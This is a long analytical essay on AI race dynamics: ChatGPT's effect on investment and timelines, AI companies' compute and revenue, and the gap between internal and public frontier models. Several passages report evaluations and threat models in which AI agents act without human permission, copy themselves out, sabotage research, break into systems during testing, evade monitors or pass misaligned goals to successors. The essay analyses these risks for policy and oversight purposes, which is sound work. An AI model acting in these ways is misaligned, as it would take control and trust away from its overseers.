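ChatGPT would then need to account for only 8% to 20% of the product-dependent part to be worth $10 billion. Christiano accepted that an increase of this size was plausible, since Habryka was using a much broader definition of investment than he had realised. He also argued in Habryka's favour that independent effects partly cancel out, because some raise investment and others lower it. A hundred independent events that each moved investment by $10 billion would typically change it by a total of only about $100 billion, since √100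 × $10 billion = $100 billion.

By this point they roughly agreed that ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of the total, but they still disagreed about how that would affect the arrival of very powerful AI.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment | About $10 billion, or 2–5% | About $10 billion, or 2–5% |
| Effect of each extra dollar, compared with average AI spending | About the same | 3 to 5 times as large |
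| Other effects | Some further acceleration | A small chance of a very large effect on the race |
| Powerful AI arrives sooner by | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

Christiano estimated one to two weeks for the increase in investment alone, or less than one week if the increase lasted only a year. His range of one to four weeks covered everything that would have been different without the ChatGPT release. Multiplying one to two weeks by Habryka's factor of three to five gives three to ten weeks, so the factor accounts for most of the disagreement. The small chance of a much more intense race accounts for much of the rest.

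The factor depends on how much of the money went to research on general AI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Habryka guessed that a dollar spent directly on such research sped up general AI's arrival about ten times as much as a dollar spent on applications. If a tenth of ordinary AI spending went to this research, the average dollar would have 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 times the effect of a dollar spent on applications. For ChatGPT's money to have three times the effect of ordinary AI spending per dollar, about half of it would have to go to research on general AI. For it to have five times the effect, 94% would.

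OpenAI's later budgets make this more believable than it may have looked in 2023. About 74% of its spending on computing power in 2024 went to research and training (see below). If all of that counts as work on general AI, each dollar OpenAI spent on computing power would be worth about 7.6 dollars spent on applications, four times the average. But the ten-to-one ratio and the one-tenth share are both guesses, and OpenAI received only part of the money. Nobody has comparable figures for what Google and Microsoft did in response to ChatGPT.

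If Christiano was right that GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most about 15 weeks, since OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. It would then have brought AI progress forward by less, because much of that progress did not depend on the boom. In that case, Habryka's range of 8 to 16 weeks looks too high, but it could still be right if GPT-4 would have made less of an impression without ChatGPT, perhaps because OpenAI would have offered it only to developers.

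Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% when UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any previous consumer application. User numbers are good evidence of salience, but weak evidence of whether the resulting money sped up research.

### More competitors, less time

Habryka worried more about the number of competitors than about the weeks. He thought Google and Microsoft were much less careful than the leading AI laboratories, and that regulation would be harder to pass with both companies fully committed to AI. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome regulation they can afford and smaller rivals can't, and thought a sudden run of impressive products might frighten the public into supporting stricter rules. The polls and laws described earlier suggest that the public did become worried, but that laws on the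 most powerful models were slow to follow.

Faster investment may not leave less time for useful safety work. Christiano argued that holding back a useful product creates an overhang, a gap between what AI can do and what people think it can do, so spending stays low for longer and then rises more sharply once people notice. He preferred that the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because companies starting from low spending could scale up very fast.

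He also expected most of the valuable safety work to happen late, when researchers could study systems that were close to being dangerous, so he thought losing a few weeks in 2023 would do little harm as long as the last stage before dangerous AI did not get shorter too. He thought these effects cancelled most of the benefit of slowing down.

His argument is strongest if something limits how fast companies can spend. Once they are spending as much as they can on chips, early investment has used up the overhang, and later progress has to wait for new factories and power plants. The argument is weaker if early investment also pays for those factories and power plants, because that investment speeds up the last stage too. Automated AI research would weaken it further, since software could improve quickly in the last stage without more chips.

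### Where the computing power goes

By 2026 there was a strong case that investment had shifted from consumer products to coding and research. AI companies' budgets for computing power are one way to test this, because chips are scarce and a chip serving customers can't train a new model at the same time.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference (running models for users). The $5 billion consists of $3 billion for training, as reported in the press, and $2 billion for research. Press reports gave only $1 billion for research, but this was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years, which Epoch AI assumed to be two. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last months of the year are projections.

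OpenAI's research share then fell. In 2025 the company split its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the total cost of that computing power at $16.3 billion and reports that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion that year, most of it on research and training.

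| Company and year | Research and training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | More than half of $6.8 billion | Less than half |

The share of OpenAI's spending that went to serving users rose sharply, which is evidence against the idea that money was moving from visible products to research. But research spending also grew, by about $3 billion. A popular product can take up a growing share of the budget and still attract enough investment to expand research.

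These categories don't correspond neatly to visible and less visible capabilities. Training the next version of ChatGPT counts as research, as did training the Sora video model, while serving users includes running coding agents for businesses. The split shows how much a company spends on future models compared with present customers, but not which capabilities it is trying to improve.

Spending on staff and other costs also leans towards research. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI spent about $19 billion of its $34 billion on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing.

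OpenAI expects to spend far more on research. It has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI. OODA Loop's *An inside look at OpenAI and Anthropic’s finances ahead of their IPOs* reports that the company expects to spend $121 billion on computing power for research alone in 2028. OpenAI projected that it would burn $85 billion that year, even after nearly doubling its sales. If that happens, investors will be paying for much research that no customer has yet asked for. These are plans, and a company seeking investment has reasons to make them ambitious.

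### Coding brings in the money

Revenue gives clearer evidence of a change. Anthropic overtook OpenAI, even though far more Americans use ChatGPT than Claude. If revenue depended on consumers, OpenAI should have been well ahead. You and Bye put OpenAI's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, at over $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. It later reported about $81 billion as of October 31 in a filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

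When customers buy its models through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own cut of sales made this way. Epoch AI estimates that cloud platforms brought in 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from running its models in 2025. If the share was similar in July, removing a quarter of Anthropic's revenue would still leave about $49 billion, more than OpenAI's total.

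You and Bye suggest that coding agents caused the 2026 surge, after becoming good enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare this with ChatGPT's launch, after which OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. The two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August.

It is harder to say how much of that money comes directly from coding tools. In February 2026, Anthropic said its coding agent, Claude Code, had run-rate revenue of more than $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's $14 billion total. That excludes revenue from the many coding tools other companies have built on Claude. Anthropic's total has since grown almost sixfold, so the 18% share may no longer hold.

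If You and Bye are right, agentic coding, a less visible capability, now has an indirect effect of its own. They describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes better AI. ChatGPT started a loop like this in 2022, but coding agents can strengthen it both by bringing in revenue and by speeding up AI research. The grid rates this indirect effect "moderate and rising", which is probably too low by now.

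Investment may still follow visible results, even if businesses see those results and consumers don't. A software company knows whether an agent has finished a job that would have taken its programmers a week, and it pays accordingly. Investors who have never written a program can read the revenue figures.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

The rating for video may be too high. OpenAI's Sora app was an immediate hit in the autumn of 2025, but by January it had dropped out of the top 100 apps in Apple's US store, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026). On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. It ended web and app access on April 26 and scheduled developers' access to end on September 24, as *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports.

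OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs between products that use a lot of computing power, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power and that OpenAI was putting chips and capital into business products. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) called Sora unprofitable and linked the decision to discontinue it to a possible stock market listing.

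When OpenAI closed Sora, it took scarce chips away from a capability that anyone could see and judge. The shortage made the choice more pressing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that by mid-2026 demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. But Sora was also losing its audience, so its closure doesn't prove that OpenAI would drop a popular consumer product, and five months later the company gave free ChatGPT users unlimited text chats.

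OpenAI told CNN that Sora's researchers would continue their work on simulating the world to advance robotics. So OpenAI gave up the part of video generation that ordinary people enjoyed and kept the less visible work on robots.

### A race that doesn't need an audience

Companies might overinvest in AI even if consumers paid no attention to it. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, models the AI boom as a contest in which a few winners take most of the market. Each firm spends to improve its own chance of winning but ignores how this lowers the other firms' chances. Part of the spending therefore affects which firms win rather than creating anything new.

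A standard textbook contest, much simpler than the BIS model, shows how this works. Suppose several identical firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. With n firms, each one does best by spending:

spending per firm = V × (n − 1) / n²

The table gives the result for a prize of $100 billion.

| Number of firms | Spending per firm | Total spending |
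|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 billion | $50 billion |
| 3 | $22 billion | $67 billion |
| 5 | $16 billion | $80 billion |
| 10 | $9 billion | $90 billion |

When more firms join, each spends less but the total rises. A product like ChatGPT can increase spending by attracting new firms or by convincing existing ones that the prize is larger. Doubling the prize doubles the spending. But the formula has no term for what consumers can see, so firms would compete just as hard for the profits from automated research if they believed those profits were as large.

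The BIS economists fitted their more detailed model to company accounts and disclosed deals, and found that firms invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. The figure rises to about three times when demand is less elastic, meaning that customers don't buy much more when the price falls. This is likely because extra capacity then brings in few new sales, so firms gain mostly at one another's expense.

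The paper compares the spending with the economic returns from AI, and its main concern is a financial crash. Anyone who thinks the race also raises catastrophic risk has a further reason to consider the spending too high. But the result depends on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the market. So far, Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI while both companies have kept growing very fast, which suggests that an early lead in this market may not last.

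In the model, the race also pushes firms to commit money early, often by borrowing or by buying stakes in one another. Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases by the end of October, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. That is about 11 times its annual run-rate revenue, and the company expects about half to come due by the end of 2030. A company with such commitments needs its models to keep getting more valuable, so holding back a dangerous one is expensive.

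The BIS model predicts that if revenue disappoints, larger booms will end in worse crashes, with firms forced to sell specialised chips at low prices. A crash would probably delay the largest training runs and give safety researchers more time. It could also make a lot of computing power cheap enough for buyers who could not have afforded it during the boom.

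## What is lost when the strongest models stay inside the company?

A company can profit from a model without selling it, by using it to build the next one. If it does this for months before release, or never releases the model at all, outsiders may not learn what the model can do or how the company is using it. Companies hold models back mainly because strangers might misuse them. Whether holding them back makes anyone safer depends on how much of the danger comes from customers rather than from the company's own use.

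### Dangers that begin before release

Companies have usually tested a model for dangerous capabilities shortly before releasing it. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this is too late for some of the worst risks. METR compared these tests with crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices, which make sense just before sale because those products mainly endanger their users. A powerful AI model can endanger everyone else while it is still in the laboratory. Thieves could steal the weights, or employees could misuse the model in secret. A model with goals its developers did not intend could sabotage research, copy itself out of the company's computers or recruit human helpers, perhaps while still in training.

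A company can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, and can stop employees from misusing it by ending internal use, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist. A company without good security could avoid that risk only by not training the model.

METR wanted companies to keep testing models before release, which can catch a model that would help customers commit cybercrime or build weapons. But it also wanted them to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A check just before public release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the policy research organisation GovAI told Gioino (2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*) that companies often run internal models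 without the safeguards they put on public ones, so published safety tests may not reflect how the companies use their models.

From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time, instead of waiting for each to launch a product. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly resistant to countermeasures.

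*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post, reports that Anthropic began using Mythos internally on February 24, in the middle of those four weeks. Anthropic didn't announce it until April, so an assessment begun at the announcement would have started at least five weeks after internal use did.

The pilot still depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have left without explanation before approving the use of its private information. If a fifth company had taken part and then dropped out, the public would not know. METR also admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its conclusions.

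### How large is the gap?

The two measures of the internal-external gap are how long the public waits for a model and how much better the internal model is during that wait.

Mythos is the example with the best-documented dates. Anthropic's staff had the first version on February 24, 2026, and selected partners got access in April. The public got its counterpart, Fable 5, in June, about 15 weeks after staff had Mythos. Within days the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and the public did not get it back until July 1, more than four months after staff first used Mythos.

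Long waits are not new. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, seven months later. But a wait of a given length hides more when AI is improving faster. If progress is steady:

gap in capability = lag × pace of progress

Scores on Anthropic's capability index, AECI, have risen about 29 points a year since October 2025, by dprkay's reading of METR's chart, compared with about 15 before. A three-month lag therefore equaled 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 points at the old pace and equals 29 × 0.25 = 7.25 points now. The last column of the table shows the effect of the pace doubling again.

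| Lag | 15 points a year | 29 points a year | 58 points a year (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 9 weeks | 2.6 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 months | 3.75 | 7.25 | 14.5 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 14.5 | 29.0 |

Jacob Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026) estimates the actual gap from the same chart. It compares Anthropic's best internal and public models day by day from late February to late September and finds an average difference of about 5 points, or 5.4 if the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable are included.

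Five points is about nine weeks of progress at the current pace. In 2022 and 2023, when AI was improving at perhaps 8 points a year, GPT-4's seven-month delay would have amounted to a little under 5 points. The comparison is rough because the 8-point figure is based on Epoch AI's finding that the pace of progress nearly doubled in 2024, and Epoch AI uses a different index. But it suggests that a nine-week delay can now hide about as much progress as a seven-month delay did then.

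If an AECI point about equals an ECI point, a 5-point lead roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. In the earlier example with a steepness of 0.1, an internal model with this lead would have a noticeable advantage but would not be superintelligent. It would succeed 62% of the time at a task the public model completes half the time.

The gap between internal and public models varies widely around its average. It widens when staff get a new model and narrows when the public gets one. dprkay noticed two unnamed internal models that scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models from the same dates, a lead of about three weeks. He took each pair to be versions of the same underlying model, so the difference may come from a little extra training. Brinton compared the best internal model with the best public one, which is closer to what matters for AI research.

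His estimate could also be too low, because METR's dates leave out any earlier use by a small team. The scores are uncertain and cover only one company. Nobody has published a comparable series for OpenAI or for earlier years, so one average is not enough to show that the gap is growing.

Companies also use their models far more intensively than outsiders do. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst quoted by Mowshowitz, roughly estimates that companies use 10,000 times as much computing power on their AIs as ordinary people do. This is plausible for the heaviest users, since the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers used more than $7,000 worth of AI a day in August, while someone with a $20 monthly subscription pays about 67 cents a day. The comparison is inexact because a subscriber may use more computing power than the subscription pays for. But even if both groups had the same model, the company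 could set thousands of agents to work on a problem while a subscriber ran one or two.

### Why the gap may grow

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap to widen if companies follow their incentives. Faster progress would widen it even if the lag stayed the same, as the table shows. Patel thinks the lag will also grow, because releasing a model will cost the company more and benefit it less.

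Before a release, a company has to build classifiers to catch misuse, design an interface, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model to do things that customers want but that are of little use in AI research, such as making slides or animated videos. A company racing to automate research would rather put that effort into the next model. Releases may also become unpopular. Patel expects AI to start automating some office jobs from end to end within a year or two. If each new model threatened another group of workers, a company might fear a public or government backlash that it could avoid by using the model only internally.

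Meanwhile, the model becomes more valuable inside the company. Patel thinks the first company to reach superintelligence would earn far more in the long run than it could by selling a little more of today's AI. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own use makes up about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. The fund also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude.

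These are an investor's estimates, but they fit other evidence that AI companies are using their own models much more. They also imply that customers still account for about two thirds of Claude's use. Anthropic has committed to spend around $900 billion, and it would risk losing those customers if a rival offered something better.

This competition is the main obstacle to the outcome Patel fears. It would weaken if one company got far ahead, or if all the leading companies held back their best models. A company could also use its secret model to train smaller ones to sell, so that its public products kept improving even as they fell further behind the secret model. But AI may make releases cheaper by doing much of the work Patel describes, including writing the software that screens for misuse.

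### Staff who doubt that release can be safe

In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made these models difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option under discussion was keeping future models for internal use only.

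Some of what these models can do is already public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. These results confirm that the companies have very capable unreleased models, but they don't show whether the models are controllable. Readers have to rely on unnamed sources for that, and worried employees may be more likely than others to talk to a reporter.

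Mills quotes replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither disputes the employees' account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic also said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed to a recent delay in pretraining that allowed more time for security work. Some employees were unconvinced and feared that executives would put profit before safety.

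Patel argues that if a company can't trust a model with the public, it shouldn't trust it to build its successor either. In his view, the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before automating AI research. If its monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a biological weapon, they probably can't catch a group of agents corrupting the next model's training data.

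This is persuasive if the danger comes from the model itself, but less so if it comes from the people using it. Suppose a model reliably does what its user wants, and one person in ten million would use it to attempt mass murder. A company with 5,000 employees would almost certainly have no such person, but a product with a billion users would have about 100. Keeping the model inside the company would then prevent a great deal of harm, although Apollo's scenario, where a few executives use an obedient model to seize power, would still be a danger.

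The employees are worried about both kinds of danger. Keeping models inside the company does much less to reduce the danger from those that were hard to control in tests, because the company is the first place they could do damage. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so even the people who run a model may not see everything it can do.

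### What outsiders lose

Users find faults that a company's own tests miss, partly because there are so many users. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of every 100,000. A company that runs 10,000 test conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A million conversations would produce about ten cases, and users of a popular chatbot have a million conversations within minutes or hours. Users also try things that testers would never think of.

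When a public product fails, thousands of people may have evidence of it. A company running thousands of AI agents internally will discover many faults even if no customers use the model, but it learns about them after the model has begun to affect its research, and it can decide whether to tell anyone.

Public use is a less reliable test of whether a model is safe for AI research. AdamYedidia, who otherwise found Patel's case convincing, doubted that a trouble-free period after release would be strong evidence of that kind of safety. Few customers give a model the chance to alter its successor's training, so a model that would do so might still behave well for them. A release can more easily expose a model that is careless or unreliable than one that waits for such a chance.

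Regulators lose a signal they rely on. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists several legal duties tied to release. California's SB 53 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report before they release a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The report must assess catastrophic risks and explain how outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act will impose the same requirements from 2027. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 calculations and requires evaluations, risk assessments and security measures before a company puts a model on the European market.

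A release is a convenient trigger for these duties because it is public, and it is the right moment to check for dangers to customers. But a company that never releases a model never has to publish a release report for it, although other rules may still apply. The duties also make release more burdensome than internal use, which adds to the incentives Patel describes and could slightly widen the gap.

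Outside researchers can't study the strongest models or use them to speed up their own work. A safety method that works on a public model may fail on a stronger one that hides its behaviour better. If AI companies' research accelerates while outside safety research relies on older models, outsiders will find it harder to check what the companies say. Others who do useful work outside the companies, such as repairing security flaws or trying to improve forecasting and negotiation, also have to use weaker models.

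A company could give selected researchers and officials early access. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that this would recover some of the benefits, but argues that a full release reveals more about what a model can do. The company chooses the early users, who tend to have particular tasks in mind. Anthropic picked its early Mythos partners largely because they maintained important software, which made sense for repairing security flaws but did little for people who study whether AI is controllable.

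The public loses early warning. METR's example was an image generator without the usual restrictions that could produce convincing photographs of events that never happened. People who know such a tool exists can be suspicious of shocking pictures, but they are easier to fool if only its owners and a few criminals know about it. Early warning also helps with less visible capabilities. A bank that knows AI can find flaws in its software may repair them sooner, and workers who see AI doing part of their job have time to prepare.

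A release lets programmers, academics, journalists and rival companies test a model and tell others what they find without its developer's permission. It doesn't guarantee that people will notice, as the reaction to GPT-5 showed.

### Reasons to hold models back

The most obvious benefit of delaying release is less misuse. Outsiders can't use an unreleased model to make a weapon or break into a bank unless somebody steals it. Secrecy also offers some protection against theft, as METR acknowledges, because thieves are less likely to target a model they have never heard of.

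A delay can also give defenders a head start, as early access to Mythos Preview did. *Beware delaying public deployment* considers a more ambitious version of this strategy, in which companies never release frontier models, so that defenders always have better AI than attackers. The post warns that this would cost companies a great deal of revenue and require unusual discipline. If a company eventually gave in and released a much stronger model, society would be less prepared than after a series of smaller improvements. The head start also lasts only until another developer catches up, and that developer might publish its model's weights.

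The post concludes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, has unclear effects over roughly one to five years, and probably makes things worse in the long run. The long-run conclusion assumes that future superintelligences will invent the most dangerous weapons. If so, safety will depend mainly on how well society has handled AI up to that point, and a public that has seen the technology develop should handle it better. Someone who expects the worst attacks to come from models only slightly better than today's has more reason to favour delay.

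The balance also differs between biology and cybersecurity. Attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology, which makes a premature release more dangerous. But a company can make a model refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering many defenders. In cybersecurity, refusals do more harm because someone who asks how to exploit a flaw may be trying to fix it. Companies may therefore be able to release a model with strict biological safeguards sooner than they can decide who should have its full cyber capabilities.

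Another reason for delay is that a public model helps rivals. They can use it to automate their own research, or train their models on its answers, a technique called distillation. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release, because it speeds up AI development in general and shrinks the leader's advantage. A company with a smaller lead has less room to slow down for safety. Anthropic has begun to block some uses of its public models for advanced AI research, which gives rivals less help but can also hinder outside safety researchers doing similar work.

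A narrow lead also makes it harder for any one company or government to dominate the rest, because others have access to similar AI. Releasing a strong model can therefore intensify a race but make a seizure of power less likely, and someone's view of the release depends partly on which danger they think is greater.

The most practical reason to delay a public release may be that it gives the company time to build safeguards. Classifiers need testing, and a company that rushes them may release a model that anyone can trick into dangerous behaviour. Using a model internally first also lets the company study its behaviour before millions of people have it. But *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that automating AI research is a poor way to trial a model, because a misaligned model could pass its goals to its successor. Staff could first use the model for lower-stakes work, such as editing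 documents or answering questions, while the company finishes its safeguards.

According to the post, companies would probably struggle to keep a dangerous superhuman model inside forever. The model might seem safe when it wasn't, work to get itself released, or escape. The company would also be under pressure to profit from it before a rival released something similar. If that is right, safety efforts have to start with the earlier models that help to build it. The post tentatively recommends against delaying a release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Delaying a release could still be a first step towards slowing both. The export controls on Fable, for example, may also have delayed some internal use, although they did not slow the model's development.

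## Should hidden progress be made public, and what would that cost?

When a company reveals what its best internal model can do, banks, hospitals and governments can prepare for it. The same news can persuade investors to spend more and rivals to hurry, as happened after ChatGPT's release. Keeping the model's abilities secret avoids this but leaves everyone outside the company unprepared. Proposals range from voluntary reports to a ban on using unreleased models for research, and their merits depend partly on how rivals react to what they learn.

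### A race in which knowledge adds risk

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the race to build the first transformative AI as a game. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions take time, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every team equally.

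A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

The winner's level of safety depends on what the teams know. With n teams, it settles at these values, where no team can gain by changing its own choice (any result above 1 means full precautions):

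- **No team knows any capability, even its own:** s = μ / (n × e)
- **Each team knows only its own capability:** s = c / (1 + (n − 1) × e)
- **Every team knows every capability:** s = Δ / e, where Δ is the leader's lead over the runner-up

The last formula follows from the runner-up's choice. If the leader picks safety s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e) × s. The runner-up accepts defeat as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e) × s. This limits s to at most Δ / e, so a leader with a tiny lead drops nearly all its precautions.

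The table applies the formulas to four examples, averaging over the possible capabilities.

| Example | Risk of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

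Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another and about themselves. Ignorance is safest in all four examples, but when a team already knows its own capability, learning about its rivals can raise or lower the risk. It raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the second example and lowers it from 56% to 42% in the third. This is because a leader who sees a comfortable lead can take full precautions and still win, but one who sees a rival close behind can't do so without risking the lead.

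A company that tests its AI systems knows roughly how capable they are, so total ignorance isn't a realistic option. At most, publicity moves companies from the middle column of results to the right-hand one, where the model gives no general reason to prefer secrecy.

The model also assumes that there is a single race with one winner and that the teams agree on how dangerous their choices are. But a company that underestimates the danger might become more careful after reading a rival's evidence. Most importantly, the model leaves out the people publicity is supposed to help, such as regulators, customers and voters, so only the teams learn anything or react.

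### The case for sharing what models can do

In *Thoughts on Sharing Information About Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano argued that telling people what existing models can and cannot do, especially models working as agents, reduces risk overall even if it also attracts investment. His argument covered sharing test results, the tests themselves, and small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results.

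One of his reasons was that companies and governments make better decisions when they understand the systems they deal with. He also thought faster progress in agents would be roughly neutral for safety, or even good, because agents built from language models did much of their work in ordinary language that people could read. And if developers neglected agents, the technology could improve very suddenly once somebody took it up.

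The argument about agents is somewhat weaker now, because leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and companies already invest so heavily in agents that there may be little potential left to unlock. The argument about better decisions has held up well. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview gave software maintainers time to fix flaws and led officials to warn banks.

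Christiano's view and the race model conflict less than they seem to. He defended publishing what existing systems can do, but didn't argue that companies should publish how to train stronger ones. The race model shows how rivals might respond to such information but leaves out how everyone else could use it.

### What Anthropic's redactions protect

Anthropic said it redacted much of the key evidence in METR's assessment to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". How well this reason justifies the redactions depends on the kind of information removed.

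Publishing a training method would help rivals directly. In the race model, it would raise their capability and shrink the leader's lead. If e is 1, a lead of 0.4 lets the leader keep 40% of full safety, and a leak that halves the lead cuts this to 20%. Someone who thinks Anthropic is more careful than its rivals has a further reason to want its methods kept secret.

Rivals can't learn Anthropic's methods from a measurement of how fast it is moving, but the measurement may make them hurry. Yet Anthropic let METR publish its main estimate, that models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz wrote that the report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. The redactions therefore did little to hide the news most likely to intensify the race, but they kept other scientists from checking it. However, it can be hard to share evidence about the pace of progress without also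 revealing methods. METR found it difficult even to describe some of the missing evidence without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Publishing safety practices can benefit everyone, because rivals can copy them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that competing companies learn about each other's work mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. Researchers at AI companies told her they read rivals' safety reports for help with practical problems such as monitoring, but she finds these reports rarely contain enough detail. She also thinks outside scientists would balance safety and speed differently, because they could suffer from a catastrophe but would gain much less than company staff from faster progress.

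According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some information relevant to safety could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Instead of making this information public, Anthropic has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

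This lets an evaluator check the company's claims while protecting its secrets, but the public has to rely on the evaluator's judgement. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that others can tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one. Readers also can't tell whether a redaction was meant mainly to slow a reckless rival or to protect Anthropic's profits, since it can do both.

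### Reports that companies could publish

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a company could report. The proposal covers any model a company uses for sensitive work, such as AI research or producing training data, even if the public can use it too. A company therefore couldn't avoid reporting on its automated research by releasing the model that does it.

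| Category | Example of what a company would report | Possible harm from publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking | Rivals learn about the company's strategy and speed up |
| Usage | How long models work without human direction | Rivals learn how the company organises its research |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors its models and tests the monitoring | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade it |
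| Governance | Who can use the models, and for what | Companies avoid looking for problems they would have to disclose |

Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures that they think have large benefits and few drawbacks: how internal models differ from public ones, what safety measures apply to them, which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, and what share of changes to its training system a human expert reviews. The last comes close to measuring the oversight gap. If the share fell, outsiders could see that checking had not kept up, without learning what the changes were. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a later version could also track the defects found, though they think those figures might have to go to regulators privately because they could reveal gaps in oversight.

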